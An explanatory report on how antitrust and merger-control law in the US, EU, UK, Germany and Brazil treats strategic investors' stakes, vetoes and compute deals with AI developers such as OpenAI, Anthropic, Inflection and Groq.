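# Antitrust treatment of strategic investors' control rights over AI developers' release and safety decisions

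## What rights do strategic investors get over AI developers, and why does antitrust law care?

A strategic investor in an AI developer is a company that is also the developer's supplier, customer, distributor or rival. Microsoft is a strategic investor in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Amazon and Google are strategic investors in Anthropic, the maker of Claude. All three investors rent out computing capacity, sell their partners' models to their own customers, and develop competing models. In return for money and computing capacity, they have obtained contractual rights, some of which affect how a developer runs its business and when it releases products.

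Antitrust law (called competition law in most countries outside the United States) is relevant to these rights because it requires rivals to make their business decisions separately. An authority may review a strong enough set of rights as a merger, and may punish a buyer that starts directing a company before the review ends. No known decision depends on a veto over an AI model's release or safety, so the law's treatment of such a veto can only be inferred by analogy from rulings on other rights, often in other industries.

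### Why developers need such partners

Training a large model takes a lot of money and many specialised chips. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the cost of the models then in training at close to $1 billion, and expected that to rise to between $5 billion and $10 billion for models in 2025 and 2026. Serving models to customers also takes chips, and demand is hard to predict. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Amodei told a developer conference in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth but grew eightyfold, on an annualised basis, in the first quarter. This caused a severe shortage of computing capacity, or compute.

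Few companies can fill such a gap. The fullest public account of how they do it is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US federal antitrust agencies. FTC staff obtained internal documents in which at least one company wrote that only a few players could get past the current state of the art, and that partnerships with cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet, were an important way for a developer to find enough compute. In late 2023, developers without such a partnership reported waiting months to rent AI chips.

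A cloud provider has more mixed reasons for investing than a venture capital fund, which profits only if its stake gains value. The provider gets much of its investment back as computing fees. One provider noted internally that if its partner ran out of money, the provider could resell the hardware or use it itself. A provider may also want to learn to build competitive models, and at least one regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete. This last motive is the difficult one for antitrust because the provider expects to compete with the developer it is funding.

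### The kinds of rights

An approval right, or veto, lets one company block another's decisions. A contract that forbids something outright can have much the same effect, because the developer must then ask its investor for permission. When OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025, OpenAI announced that it could now release open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, if they met certain capability criteria. The word "now" implies that the earlier terms had restricted such releases.

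Joint review gives an investor less formal power than a veto. In a document for the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, Microsoft described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran with OpenAI. The two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release, and the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft did not say that either company could block a release. A competition authority would care more about how such a board handles disagreements than about what it is called.

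A board seat gives its holder a vote on the developer's largest decisions, while a board observer attends meetings and reads the board's papers but does not vote. Microsoft held an observer seat at OpenAI until July 2024. When it gave up the seat, a spokesperson said Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI. An investor can also have an information right, which is a contractual right to receive another company's non-public information and does not require a seat.

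A compute agreement is a contract to supply the capacity that trains or runs a developer's models. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 to use data centres in Memphis, as reported in The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. Either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's stock market filing. SpaceX also owns xAI, which makes the rival model Grok, so Anthropic is buying capacity from a competitor.

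Exclusivity ties a developer to one supplier or distributor. For example, OpenAI named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019. Milder forms include a right of first refusal, which requires the developer to offer new business to its partner before going elsewhere, and a right to receive new products first. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced in April 2026, its products still ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. An investor may also get a licence to use the developer's models. Under the same terms, Microsoft keeps such a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive.

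The last kind is the call option, a right but not an obligation to buy a company or its shares on agreed terms. In April 2026 SpaceX announced that it could either acquire Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for their joint work, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the partnership also drew on SpaceX's Colossus supercomputer. An option by itself gives its holder no say in how the target does business, but combined with compute that the target needs and the prospect of a $60 billion purchase, it may give the holder considerable influence even if the contract grants no approval rights.

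### What the FTC staff found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over documents and answer questions about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It acted under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency compel answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied material through September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings in January 2025. The staff blacked out many passages and attributed most findings to "at least one" partnership to protect trade secrets, so it is hard to tell which terms belong to which partnership.

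According to publicly available figures, Microsoft invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares. In more than one partnership, the investor also had a right to part of the developer's revenue, and some companies had recognised in writing that the investor might buy the developer outright. Anthropic had in turn committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's. The FTC staff called this circular spending and saw it as a way for the investor to limit its losses.

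The orders demanded documents on each investor's part in its partner's strategic decisions, including the launch, pricing and discontinuation of products. The published findings on this are limited. At least one partnership allowed the investor's executives to consult with or advise the developer. One gave the investor input on a subject that the FTC redacted, and at least one gave it advance notice of important decisions. The staff thought investors could use these rights to influence developers, and added that the companies had used them to differing degrees. The unredacted text doesn't describe a veto over the release of a model, but the redacted passages might.

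The finding closest to release decisions concerns parity, a developer's promise to treat a partner's cloud no worse than its own sales channel. In at least one partnership, parity barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud, and from reserving a substantially better model for its direct customers.

Investors got information more readily than control. One investor saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. At least one partnership provided for employees to work inside the other company, which one respondent called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Another investor had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Another document described a partnership as a multi-year crystal ball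 into future AI infrastructure needs.

The staff drew three concerns from this. An investor might favour its partner and leave other developers short of chips or engineers. Spending commitments, exclusivity and software written for one maker's chips might make it costly for a developer to leave. Investors might also use what they learned to build competing products. The staff did not claim that any of this had happened unlawfully, and said that measuring the effect on competition would require evidence from companies outside the study.

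Two of the five commissioners thought that, given this caution, the study should have left out the concerns. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, voted to publish the study but dissented from the section on concerns, calling it speculation that a quick look at three partnerships could not support. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, joined that dissent and suggested that future work instead examine whether contracts between cloud providers and developers contain design requirements that restrict what consumers may see or say. Holyoak was concerned with free speech, but safety conditions on a model would be the same sort of design requirement.

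The objection applies strongly to the study's forecasts but only weakly to its account of the contracts, which rests on the companies' own documents and which the dissent did not cover. The objection gained practical importance three days later, when President Trump made Ferguson chairman of the FTC. In August 2025, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the study's significance as uncertain. The study is still useful as evidence of what these contracts contain, but much less useful as a guide to what the FTC would challenge.

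### Merger review, the waiting period and gun-jumping

In a merger review, an authority examines whether an acquisition harms competition. Authorities prefer to do this before the companies combine, because afterwards staff have moved, the companies have shared their secrets, and a court can hardly restore the two businesses to what they were.

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (the HSR Act) requires the buyer and target in a large acquisition to notify the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division, then wait, usually 30 days, before completing the deal. If the agency handling the deal wants to look further, it sends a second request, a long demand for documents. This extends the wait until both companies have complied and, in most cases, for another 30 days after that. The European Union, Germany and Brazil also forbid companies to close a notifiable deal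 before clearance. The United Kingdom makes notification voluntary, but its competition authority can order the companies to stay separate while it investigates.

Gun-jumping means taking control of a target company, or coordinating with it as if the two had already merged, before the law allows. Suppose a buyer signs an agreement to acquire a software company and, two weeks into the HSR Act's waiting period, tells it to cancel a product. The buyer has paid nothing and owns no shares, but it is already running the business. The question under the HSR Act is whether the buyer has beneficial ownership, meaning the substance of ownership, such as the gains, losses and decisions, regardless of who holds title. If the two companies compete, their agreement to cancel the product may also be illegal under the Sherman Act, the older US statute against cartels, which applies even if the deal was too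 small to require HSR notification.

Some restrictions on a target before a merger closes are ordinary. A buyer that has agreed on a price does not want the target to sell its best assets or take on heavy debt in the meantime, so merger agreements include promises not to do so, known as interim covenants. It is difficult to tell when these covenants go beyond protecting the value the buyer agreed to pay for and let the buyer manage the target's business.

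### Two separate questions

Disputes about an investor's rights over a developer can concern two different things, and an answer to one does not settle the other.

One question is whether the rights make the deal a reviewable merger. To answer it, an authority looks at what the investor can decide and for how long. A veto may count even if the investor has never used it, because the developer knows about it and plans accordingly. Jurisdictions differ on how much influence is needed, and some review minority shareholdings that carry no control. Freshfields' *AI Dealmaking in an Era of Industrial Policy* (2026) advises that board representation or veto rights may attract scrutiny even where the parties need not file, and that the US agencies can challenge an acquisition that did not require notification.

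The other question is whether the investor used control before review ended. A buyer that has notified a lawful merger can still break the law by approving the target's product launches during the waiting period. If the investor's rights never amounted to a notifiable acquisition, there is no waiting period to violate, and only the rules on agreements between companies apply.

In AI, authorities have mostly gone no further than asking whether merger law applies. In *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, Vaithyanathan (2026) counted eight transactions between leading AI developers and large technology companies that authorities in four jurisdictions had reviewed since late 2023, and found that nearly all fell outside merger law. Vaithyanathan, a policy analyst, considers this a blind spot because minority stakes, compute agreements and access to boards can together make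 a developer highly dependent on an investor, even if none of them alone meets the threshold for merger control. Vaithyanathan concedes that a test broad enough to catch dispersed influence would also catch ordinary investment.

### Why release and safety decisions matter to competition

AI developers compete by releasing better models sooner and at lower prices, so a rival that influences the timing or terms of a release also influences competition. If the rival can delay a launch, customers have fewer models to choose from, and some will sign long contracts with existing sellers. If it can set conditions, it affects what the model does and who may use it. Even if it only learns the launch date, it can bring forward its own launch or cut prices the week before. The parity term that the FTC staff found creates part of this risk even without a veto, because a developer that must launch on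 its partner's cloud has to tell the partner about the release in advance and then depends on the partner's engineers to be ready.

Whether an investor would want to delay its own partner is less obvious, since it shares in the partner's success. The trade-off is simple to write down. Let *s* be the investor's share of the developer's profit, *L* the profit that the developer loses through the delay, *F* the profit that the investor loses on hosting the model, and *G* what it gains from customers who buy its own model instead. Delay pays when

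*G* > *sL* + *F*.

Suppose an investor owns 25% of a developer, and sabotaging the developer would cost it $400 million and the investor $50 million in hosting profit. The investor would come out ahead only if its own model brought in more than $150 million extra, whereas a supplier with no stake would lose only the hosting profit. A large stake therefore gives some protection against sabotage, but it also raises the chance that an authority will find that the investor has control.

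Safety conditions complicate the antitrust analysis because they can raise or lower quality. Holding back a model until it passes a test for dangerous capabilities reduces what customers can buy in the meantime, but may give them a better product later. A rival with the same contractual right can also use it to delay a release, and outsiders can have trouble telling the two uses apart.

The SpaceX compute agreement shows how a supplier might come to hold such a power. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, claimed in a reply on X that the company has the right to take back its computers if Anthropic's AI does things "that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the press release had not mentioned the clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did. If it does, the head of a competing developer would have a basis for judging Anthropic's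 conduct and taking away the computers that serve its customers. The clause may matter less than it seems to, because SpaceX's filing includes a 90-day exit, and a company that can leave on notice does not have to give a safety reason.

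## Which AI deals must be notified, and which escape review?

A company that buys a large AI developer outright will usually have to notify the US authorities beforehand, but one that invests the same amount through notes, non-voting shares or a licence may not have to file anything. US notification depends mostly on the legal form and price of what the investor acquires, and very little on whether the investor can veto a model's release.

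The US agencies can challenge a deal even if nobody had to notify it, and according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide by practising lawyers, no limitation period stops them from doing so years later. Late challenges are hard to win, though. The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC lost in November 2025, when the judge found that it had not proved a monopoly in social media, and it has appealed.

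### The US test, step by step

The FTC adjusts the HSR Act's thresholds every year. Since February 2026, the Act has covered acquisitions that leave the buyer holding more than $133.9 million of the target's voting shares, assets or non-corporate interests. If the holding is worth $535.5 million or less, the companies generally have to notify only if one has at least $267.8 million in annual sales or total assets and the other has at least $26.8 million. Above $535.5 million, the size of the companies does not matter.

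These values include what the buyer already holds. If an investor owns voting shares in a developer worth $100 million and buys another $40 million worth, it crosses the threshold, although neither holding would alone. Large AI investments easily meet these tests, so whether a deal must be notified usually depends on what the investor gets for its money.

Voting shares in a corporation, meaning shares that let their holder vote for directors, count toward notification even in small percentages. Assets also count, and an exclusive licence can be an asset. An interest in a non-corporate entity, such as a partnership or a limited liability company (LLC), counts only if it gives the buyer control, which means a right to at least half of the entity's profits, or of its assets if it dissolves. Control of a corporation means holding at least half of its voting shares or having a present contractual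 power to name at least half of its directors.

Much of what strategic investors get from AI developers falls outside these categories. Non-voting shares do, because they carry no vote for directors. Notes that convert into voting shares, and options to buy such shares, generally need no filing until the holder converts or exercises them. At that point the holder must file and wait like any other buyer. The FTC office that runs the filing system has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset, whatever its price. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that hiring people, even key people, is not an acquisition under the Act either. A contract for computing capacity is ordinarily a purchase of a service rather than a business.

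Under these rules, an investor could hold $10 billion of non-voting shares and a veto over every model release without filing anything, because a veto over releases is not a vote for directors. Another investor with 11% of the votes, worth $600 million, would have to notify even if it had no say over releases. The advantage of such categories is that lawyers can apply them without first settling who influences whom. The United Kingdom instead tests for material influence, and the European Union for decisive influence.

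A passive investor need not notify a purchase that leaves it with 10% or less of a company's voting shares. The purchase must be solely for investment, which under the FTC's rules means that the investor has no intention of taking part in the company's "basic business decisions". When the FTC issued the rules in 1978, it listed conduct that could be inconsistent with that purpose, including nominating a director, having an employee sit on the board and competing with the company. A competitor is suspect because it has its own business reasons to care what the company decides.

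A pension fund with 5% of a developer's votes can therefore rely on the exemption, but a cloud provider that sells competing models probably can't. If the provider also had the right to approve releases, it would struggle to claim that it meant to stay out of business decisions. An investor that is content with non-voting shares doesn't need the exemption.

### One investment in three forms

Suppose a cloud provider with its own competing models invests $10 billion in a developer, which is worth $100 billion after the investment. In each version of the deal, the provider also gets a contractual veto over new model releases.

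| What the provider buys | Must it notify first? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shares with 10% of the votes | Yes. The value is far above $535.5 million, and a competitor with a veto is unlikely to count as a passive investor | A purely passive purpose |
| Notes that convert into the same shares | No | Conversion, which requires a filing and a wait beforehand |
| A right to 10% of the profits of an LLC | No, because 10% does not give control | A right to 50% of the profits, or of the assets on dissolution |

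The money and the veto are the same in every row, but only the purchase of voting shares requires advance notice to the agencies. With notes, the provider could use its veto for years before anyone reviewed the investment, and if the notes converted into non-voting shares, it might never have to notify. With an LLC, the provider could raise its share of the profits to 49% and still file nothing, because US control of an LLC depends on financial rights, not on who makes the decisions. A founder who chose the LLC form for tax reasons may therefore have unintentionally determined whether the government is notified of the developer's largest investments before they close.

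### Rule 801.90 and Nvidia's deal with Groq

Because whether a deal must be notified depends so much on its form, companies have a reason to choose a form that avoids a filing. Rule 801.90 limits this choice. It requires the agencies to disregard any transaction or device used for the purpose of avoiding the HSR Act, and to apply the Act to "the substance of the transaction".

The agencies have used this rule only occasionally, mostly against fairly blatant arrangements. In the late 1980s, some investors had investment banks buy shares for them, with side agreements to transfer the shares later. Because the bank and the investor were legally separate, neither appeared to cross the threshold. Donald Trump, one of these investors, agreed in 1988 to pay $750,000 to settle.

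A later case involved instruments that look more like those in AI investments. Toshiba needed to sell its medical equipment business and book the proceeds before its financial year ended on 31 March 2016, which left no time for merger review. Canon paid $6.1 billion for one non-voting share and options over the ordinary voting shares, while a holding company created by Toshiba took the existing voting shares for a nominal sum. Canon exercised the options in December, after clearance. The agencies alleged that Canon had held beneficial ownership since March, because Canon, rather than the holding company, bore all the risk of gain or loss from the business. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million in 2019.

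Using non-voting shares and options therefore does not guarantee that a deal escapes notification. But Canon had already paid in full, and exercising its options cost almost nothing, so little remained except the formal transfer. An investor that holds a tenth of a developer through notes, and has no agreed way to acquire the rest, has not bought the company in stages. In November 2025 the FTC warned the drug companies Novo Nordisk and Metsera about a plan for another staged purchase, in which Novo would pay $6 billion up front for convertible stock and file under the HSR Act only afterwards. Pfizer bought Metsera instead.

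Nvidia's deal with Groq raises a different problem, because no later step was planned. Groq (unrelated to xAI's Grok) designs chips for inference, the running of finished AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, announced that it would pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology. Many of Groq's key employees, including its founder and chief executive, its president and its core engineers, took jobs at Nvidia. Groq remained an independent company, with a cloud service and the right to license its technology to others. The companies apparently made no HSR filing.

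In this kind of deal, which lawyers call an acquihire or reverse acquihire, the buyer takes the staff and a licence but does not buy the company. On 19 March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to ask whether Nvidia had chosen the structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny. They argued that the licence was non-exclusive only in a weak sense, since Groq's technology would fall behind without its engineers and other companies would have less reason to license it. In February, they and Senator Ron Wyden had complained to the agencies about this deal and five others like it.

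HSF Kramer defends the structure as lawful. It notes that Nvidia used no hidden agent and did not pay early for something it would formally acquire later, and that the parties did not plan to move ownership after a clearance. In the firm's view, companies have no more duty to choose a notifiable structure than taxpayers have to choose the one taxed most. But it accepts that a licence can be exclusive in practice, for example if the licensor dissolves after granting it.

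FTC staff have taken a stricter view. After the Canon case, they wrote that the rule applies if the benefit that motivated a deal's structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing, even if the parties had a legitimate reason to hurry. Under that approach, much depends on Nvidia's motive. If it wanted only Groq's technology and people and had no use for the cloud business, the structure had a purpose apart from the filing. If it wanted the engineers at work within weeks instead of after a long review, the benefit was of the same kind as Toshiba's.

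Proof of motive might still not be enough, because once the agencies disregard the deal's form, they have to show that what remains is an acquisition the Act covers. For Groq, they would have to argue that the licence and the staff together were the business, which is close to what the senators said. The cases HSF Kramer describes all ended in settlements, so they offer little guidance on this point.

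Officials' public statements have leaned towards the senators' view. *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the FTC's top antitrust official said on 26 March that reverse acquihires appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting. If that is their sole purpose, they fail the staff's test. Earlier that month, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division had called reverse acquihires a red flag.

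### How four jurisdictions treated Microsoft and Inflection

Authorities outside the United States have been more willing to treat licensing a company's technology and hiring its staff as a merger. The main example is Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection AI, the maker of the chatbot Pi. Microsoft licensed Inflection's technology and hired its co-founders and almost all of its staff, while Inflection remained a separate company.

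In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in September 2024 that the team and its know-how were a business that had passed to Microsoft. This gave it jurisdiction, and it cleared the deal on the merits. UK notification is voluntary, so the CMA did not need to show that Microsoft had broken a duty to file.

Germany's Federal Cartel Office reached a similar view of the deal in November 2024 but could not review it. German law covers some acquisitions of companies with little revenue if the price exceeds €400 million, but the target must have substantial operations in Germany, and the office found that Inflection did not.

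The European Commission also thought the deal was a concentration, the EU term for a merger, but the companies' revenues were too low for it to act alone. Seven member states asked it to take the case. In September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a dispute over the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail that member states cannot refer deals they have no power to review themselves. The seven then withdrew their requests, and the Commission closed the procedure.

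Brazil went furthest by ordering notification of the Inflection deal. Its law requires notification when one group has revenue in Brazil of at least R$750 million and another has at least R$75 million. Inflection did not meet the lower threshold, but Article 88(7) of the competition law lets the authority, CADE, call in a deal below the thresholds within a year of closing. CADE opened its inquiry in 2024, and its commissioners voted unanimously on 13 May 2026 to order notification within 30 days, according to the tribunal's minutes, *Ata da 265ª Sessão Ordinária de Julgamento* (2026).

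José Levi, the commissioner in charge of the case, reasoned that an AI start-up's main assets are often its intellectual property and its people. According to CADE, he concluded that the arrangement followed the economic logic of a conventional acquisition despite its unusual form. Microsoft had filed by 24 June (Baumert, 2026, *Microsoft-Inflection AI deal set for Brazil CADE fast‑track review*), and Brazil cleared the deal without restrictions (MLex, *Brazil clears Microsoft-Inflection AI deal after Tribunal required notification*).

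The CMA and CADE, the only two authorities that examined the deal's effects on competition, both let it stand. The authorities disagreed over jurisdiction, which often depended on Inflection's small local revenue and the extent of each authority's powers. All four agreed that a company can acquire a business by hiring its staff and licensing its technology.

### Brazil's other AI decisions

CADE has reviewed more of these arrangements than most authorities, and the reasons for its decisions vary. It dismissed three other cases at the same session in May. Vaithyanathan describes them as cleared on the same grounds, but CADE gave a different reason for one.

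Revenue was decisive in two of the cases. Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli maker of software for managing AI computing, did not meet the revenue test, and Run:ai did no business in Brazil. CADE considered using its call-in power but found no harm that would justify it. Microsoft's deal with the French developer Mistral, which combined an investment, supercomputing capacity and distribution of Mistral's models on Azure, also failed the test. Microsoft held less than 5% of Mistral, and Levi found that it had not acquired control. The companies had told CADE that Microsoft's rights served only to protect its investment, according to TNOnline's *Cade arquiva investigação de parceria estabelecida entre Microsoft e Mistral AI*. Minority investors commonly defend their vetoes this way, but the reported reasoning does not specify which rights Microsoft had.

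Google's deal with Character.AI, a chatbot company, was a closer call. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders and some of its staff. The commissioner in charge, Camila Cabral Pires Alves, thought that the deal had features that could justify a review but that ordering one so long afterwards would be disproportionate. TNOnline's *Cade arquiva investigação sobre aquisição de startup de IA de brasileiro* reports that CADE also had a practical reason not to order one, because it must either require a full notification or do nothing. In the UK, by contrast, companies can send the CMA a short preliminary paper and let it decide whether to look further. The tribunal also had its staff open inquiries into Google's similar deals with Windsurf, which makes AI coding tools, and Hume AI, apparently to catch the next such deals earlier.

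The decision most relevant to investors' rights came on 23 September 2026, when the tribunal closed its case on Amazon and Anthropic. Amazon's minority stake did not meet the revenue test, so the remaining question was whether the partnership was an associative contract, Brazilian law's term for an agreement in which companies run a common enterprise and share its risks and results. Gazeta's *Cade arquiva investigação sobre parceria Amazon-Anthropic para IA generativa* reports that Levi looked for but did not find a common decision-making body, a shared budget or accounts, a mixed team, jointly owned assets, joint pricing, common sales targets or joint responsibility to customers.

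Levi nevertheless saw growing interdependence and said that the arrangement had moved closer to a common enterprise. It fell short of one because the allocation of decision-making power had not changed in kind. The tribunal left open another review if the relationship changes, and its interim president, Diogo Thomson, called the vote a precedent for future AI cases. The reported reasoning does not cover model releases. By analogy, though, a joint board that decided when Anthropic's models could launch would be a common decision-making body and would change who held the power to decide.

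Ordinary acquisitions are much easier to review. SpaceX signed a $60 billion merger agreement with Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, on 16 June 2026. *Cade libera compra da Anysphere pela SpaceX* (Bucco, 2026) reports that CADE's technical office cleared the deal without conditions on 16 July, after a fast-track review that looked at AI coding tools and large language models. CADE took about two years to deal with Microsoft's hiring of a start-up's staff.

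### Would a wider test work better?

Vaithyanathan's criticism of merger law applies to thresholds in general. Companies know exactly where the thresholds lie, and advisory firms describe deal structure as a main tool for managing merger risk. Thresholds may therefore do little to restrain deals that lawyers have designed to fall outside them. Meanwhile, the developer becomes more dependent on the investor, and by the time an authority has grounds to act, the developer may find it expensive to leave.

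Levi's account of Amazon and Anthropic gives this argument some support, since it describes two companies growing closer through steps that, even together, did not bring the deal within Brazilian merger law. But so far the critics have shown a gap in jurisdiction more clearly than a loss of competition. The two authorities that reached the merits of the Inflection deal found no reason to block it, and CADE saw no sign of harm in the Mistral partnership. These authorities may have looked too early to see damage.

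The usual reply is that a wider test would catch ordinary investment. Davis Polk, a law firm, argues more specifically that acquihires and non-exclusive licences are hard to define, and that a careless rule could trigger a large volume of filings for everyday business deals. US companies notified 2,555 transactions in the year to September 2026, according to the preliminary count in Robinson (2026), *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*. Companies sign non-exclusive software licences and hire engineers from one another all the time, so even a small fraction of those deals could far exceed that number.

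A call-in power like Brazil's avoids too many filings, because companies file only when the authority asks. But it leaves them unsure whether they will have to file. Microsoft received its order two years after it had hired Inflection's staff. A simple preliminary check like Britain's, with a short deadline for the authority to respond, would reduce that uncertainty.

US reform has so far mostly concerned what companies must write in a filing rather than who must file. In February 2025 the FTC introduced a longer HSR form that asked, among other things, for descriptions of the supply relationships between the merging companies. A federal court in Texas vacated it a year later. According to Mondaq, the main reason was that the FTC had not shown that the benefits outweighed the cost to filers, and could not name one illegal merger in the old form's 46 years that the new form would have prevented.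 The old form returned on 19 March 2026, after an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling. The effect on AI deals is modest. A cloud provider that notifies an investment now has less to explain about the computing capacity it also sells to the developer, but the ruling did not change which investments it must notify.

On 25 March the FTC (2026) and the Justice Department asked for public comment on further changes to the premerger notification rules. Willkie's *FTC and DOJ Launch Joint Public Inquiry into HSR Act Premerger Notification* (2026) quotes their concern about "an uptick in business transactions" that companies do not report. The agencies also asked about investors who use securities to influence a company's competitive decisions, including policies that affect "prices, quality, or output". The timing of a model's release affects output, and safety conditions affect quality,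 so a rule with that wording could cover investors who have a say over either.

Such a rule might remove exemptions. Paul Weiss (2026) reports that the agencies may cut back or eliminate several longstanding ones, and Mondaq lists the investment-only exemption among them. Removing that exemption alone would do little about strategic investors in AI, who often either don't qualify for it or don't buy voting shares. To cover their deals, the FTC would have to change how it treats non-voting shares, notes, LLC interests or licences.

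None of this is close to taking effect. The FTC has told the court that it expects to propose a rule by the end of 2026. National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers* reported that in November the agency was still reviewing comments and the appeal over the old rule was on hold until 31 December. Mondaq expects a final rule in early to mid-2028. In the meantime, the Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, can hold hearings on unreported AI deals, but they cannot dictate the rule.

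UK reform is moving towards a more predictable and probably narrower jurisdiction. In March 2025 the government said it would consult on legislation to clarify two of the tests for when the CMA can review a deal, share of supply and material influence. The share of supply test lets the CMA review a merger if the companies together supply a large enough part of some product or service in the UK, and gives it considerable freedom to define that product or service. Investors would benefit from knowing in advance which rights count as material influence, but they could then leave those rights out of their contracts. The CMA was able to examine minority investments in AI developers partly because of the flexibility that the government now wants to reduce.

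## When does a right to approve decisions amount to control?

An investor that can veto any of a developer's model releases probably controls the developer under EU merger law, but not under the US HSR Act. The US test is based on votes, profits and board appointments, whereas the European tests depend on what the investor can make the developer do or stop it from doing. These tests apply to an investor with a continuing stake even when no merger is pending. Approval rights in a signed merger agreement raise a separate problem, because the buyer must not take control before the law allows it.

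### The legal tests

Under the HSR Act, an investor controls a corporation if it holds at least half of the votes or can appoint at least half of the board, and controls an LLC if it has a right to at least half of the profits or assets. A right to appoint directors counts only if the investor has "the contractual power presently to designate" them, as quoted in vLex's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Regulations*. On a natural reading, a right to appoint most of the board if the developer defaults on a loan gives no control until the default.

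Votes and rights to appoint directors can be combined to establish control. Staff at the FTC (1999) agreed that an individual with a third of a company's votes and a contractual right to name one of its three directors controlled it, although neither would have been enough alone. Power over the company's operations does not count toward control. In another letter to the FTC, a company's lawyers argued that a 20% shareholder lacked control under the Act despite having substantial control over a subsidiary's direct operations, and the wording of the definition supports their argument.

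Buying voting shares can require a filing under US merger law even if the investor lacks control. Except with LLCs, control mainly determines which companies belong to the same group, as Chambers explains.

The EU Merger Regulation defines control as the possibility of exercising decisive influence on a company, through rights, contracts or any other means. Under the European Commission's (2008) Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice, a guide to which deals count as mergers, a company has decisive influence if it can determine another's strategic commercial decisions, and usually even if it can only block them. A shareholder has what the Commission calls "negative sole control" if it is the only one able to block strategic decisions but cannot impose them. If two shareholders can each block such decisions, they have joint control because both must agree to them. Founders who hold most of an AI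 developer's votes could therefore share control with an investor that can veto its strategy.

The Notice still appears to be in force, unamended, and Chambers lists it among current guidance in 2026. The Commission is replacing its 2004 and 2008 guidelines on assessing a merger's effects, and planned to finish in the last quarter of 2026, according to the European Commission's *Review merger guidelines* (2026). Those guidelines apply once a deal counts as a merger. The new text does not rewrite EU competition law, according to The Business Times' *Europe rewrites merger playbook in bid to rival US, China*. The Merger Regulation, which contains the definition of control, is not under review, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission issues new draft merger control guidelines launches public consultation* (2026).

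UK law sets a lower threshold. The Enterprise Act 2002 covers anyone able "to control or materially to influence the policy" of a company, even without a controlling interest in it. This creates three levels: material influence over policy, control of policy in practice (the CMA calls this de facto control), and a controlling interest, normally a majority of the votes. Moving up a level can count as a new merger, so the outcome of the CMA's inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI depended on whether Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control.

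A stake of 25% or more generally gives material influence, and a smaller one can do so together with a board seat, according to Willkie's *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026). The broadcaster BSkyB had material influence over its rival ITV in 2007 with a 17.9% stake, partly because so few other shareholders voted that BSkyB could probably block special resolutions. A right to appoint one director is unlikely to be enough alone, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA follows through on 4Ps promises with proposed amendments to mergers guidance*, which describes the CMA's 2025 draft guidance. The CMA looks at how many directors there are, what they decide and whose agreement they need. Drawing on its AI cases, it also wrote in the draft that an investor can have material influence over a company that depends on it financially.

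An investor with only non-voting shares can also come under review. Clifford Chance, in comments to the CMA, noted that the authority had examined whether Google's other rights over Anthropic might give it influence, even though Google had no votes or board seat. The firm wanted the CMA to explain how such holdings could amount to material influence. A bill would have given investors a closed list of relevant factors, but the government appears to have shelved it, as Travers Smith's *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026) reported in November. The CMA therefore keeps its wide discretion for now, although Travers Smith expects it to use that discretion more cautiously.

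Germany's competition act treats a deal as a merger if the buyer acquires 25% or 50% of a company's shares or votes, or gains control of it in roughly the EU sense. The act also covers any other link that enables one company to exercise a "competitively significant influence" on another. The legislature added this category to catch buyers who stopped just short of 25%. The influence must let the investor pursue its own competitive interests through the target. Under German practice, it must also rest on company law, for example on shares or board rights, so a supply contract is not enough by itself. In 2008 the Federal Cartel Office prohibited the industrial group A-TEC from holding 13.75% of Norddeutsche Affinerie, a copper producer, where low attendance at shareholder meetings gave the stake a larger share of the votes cast.

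### Vetoes that confer control and vetoes that protect a minority

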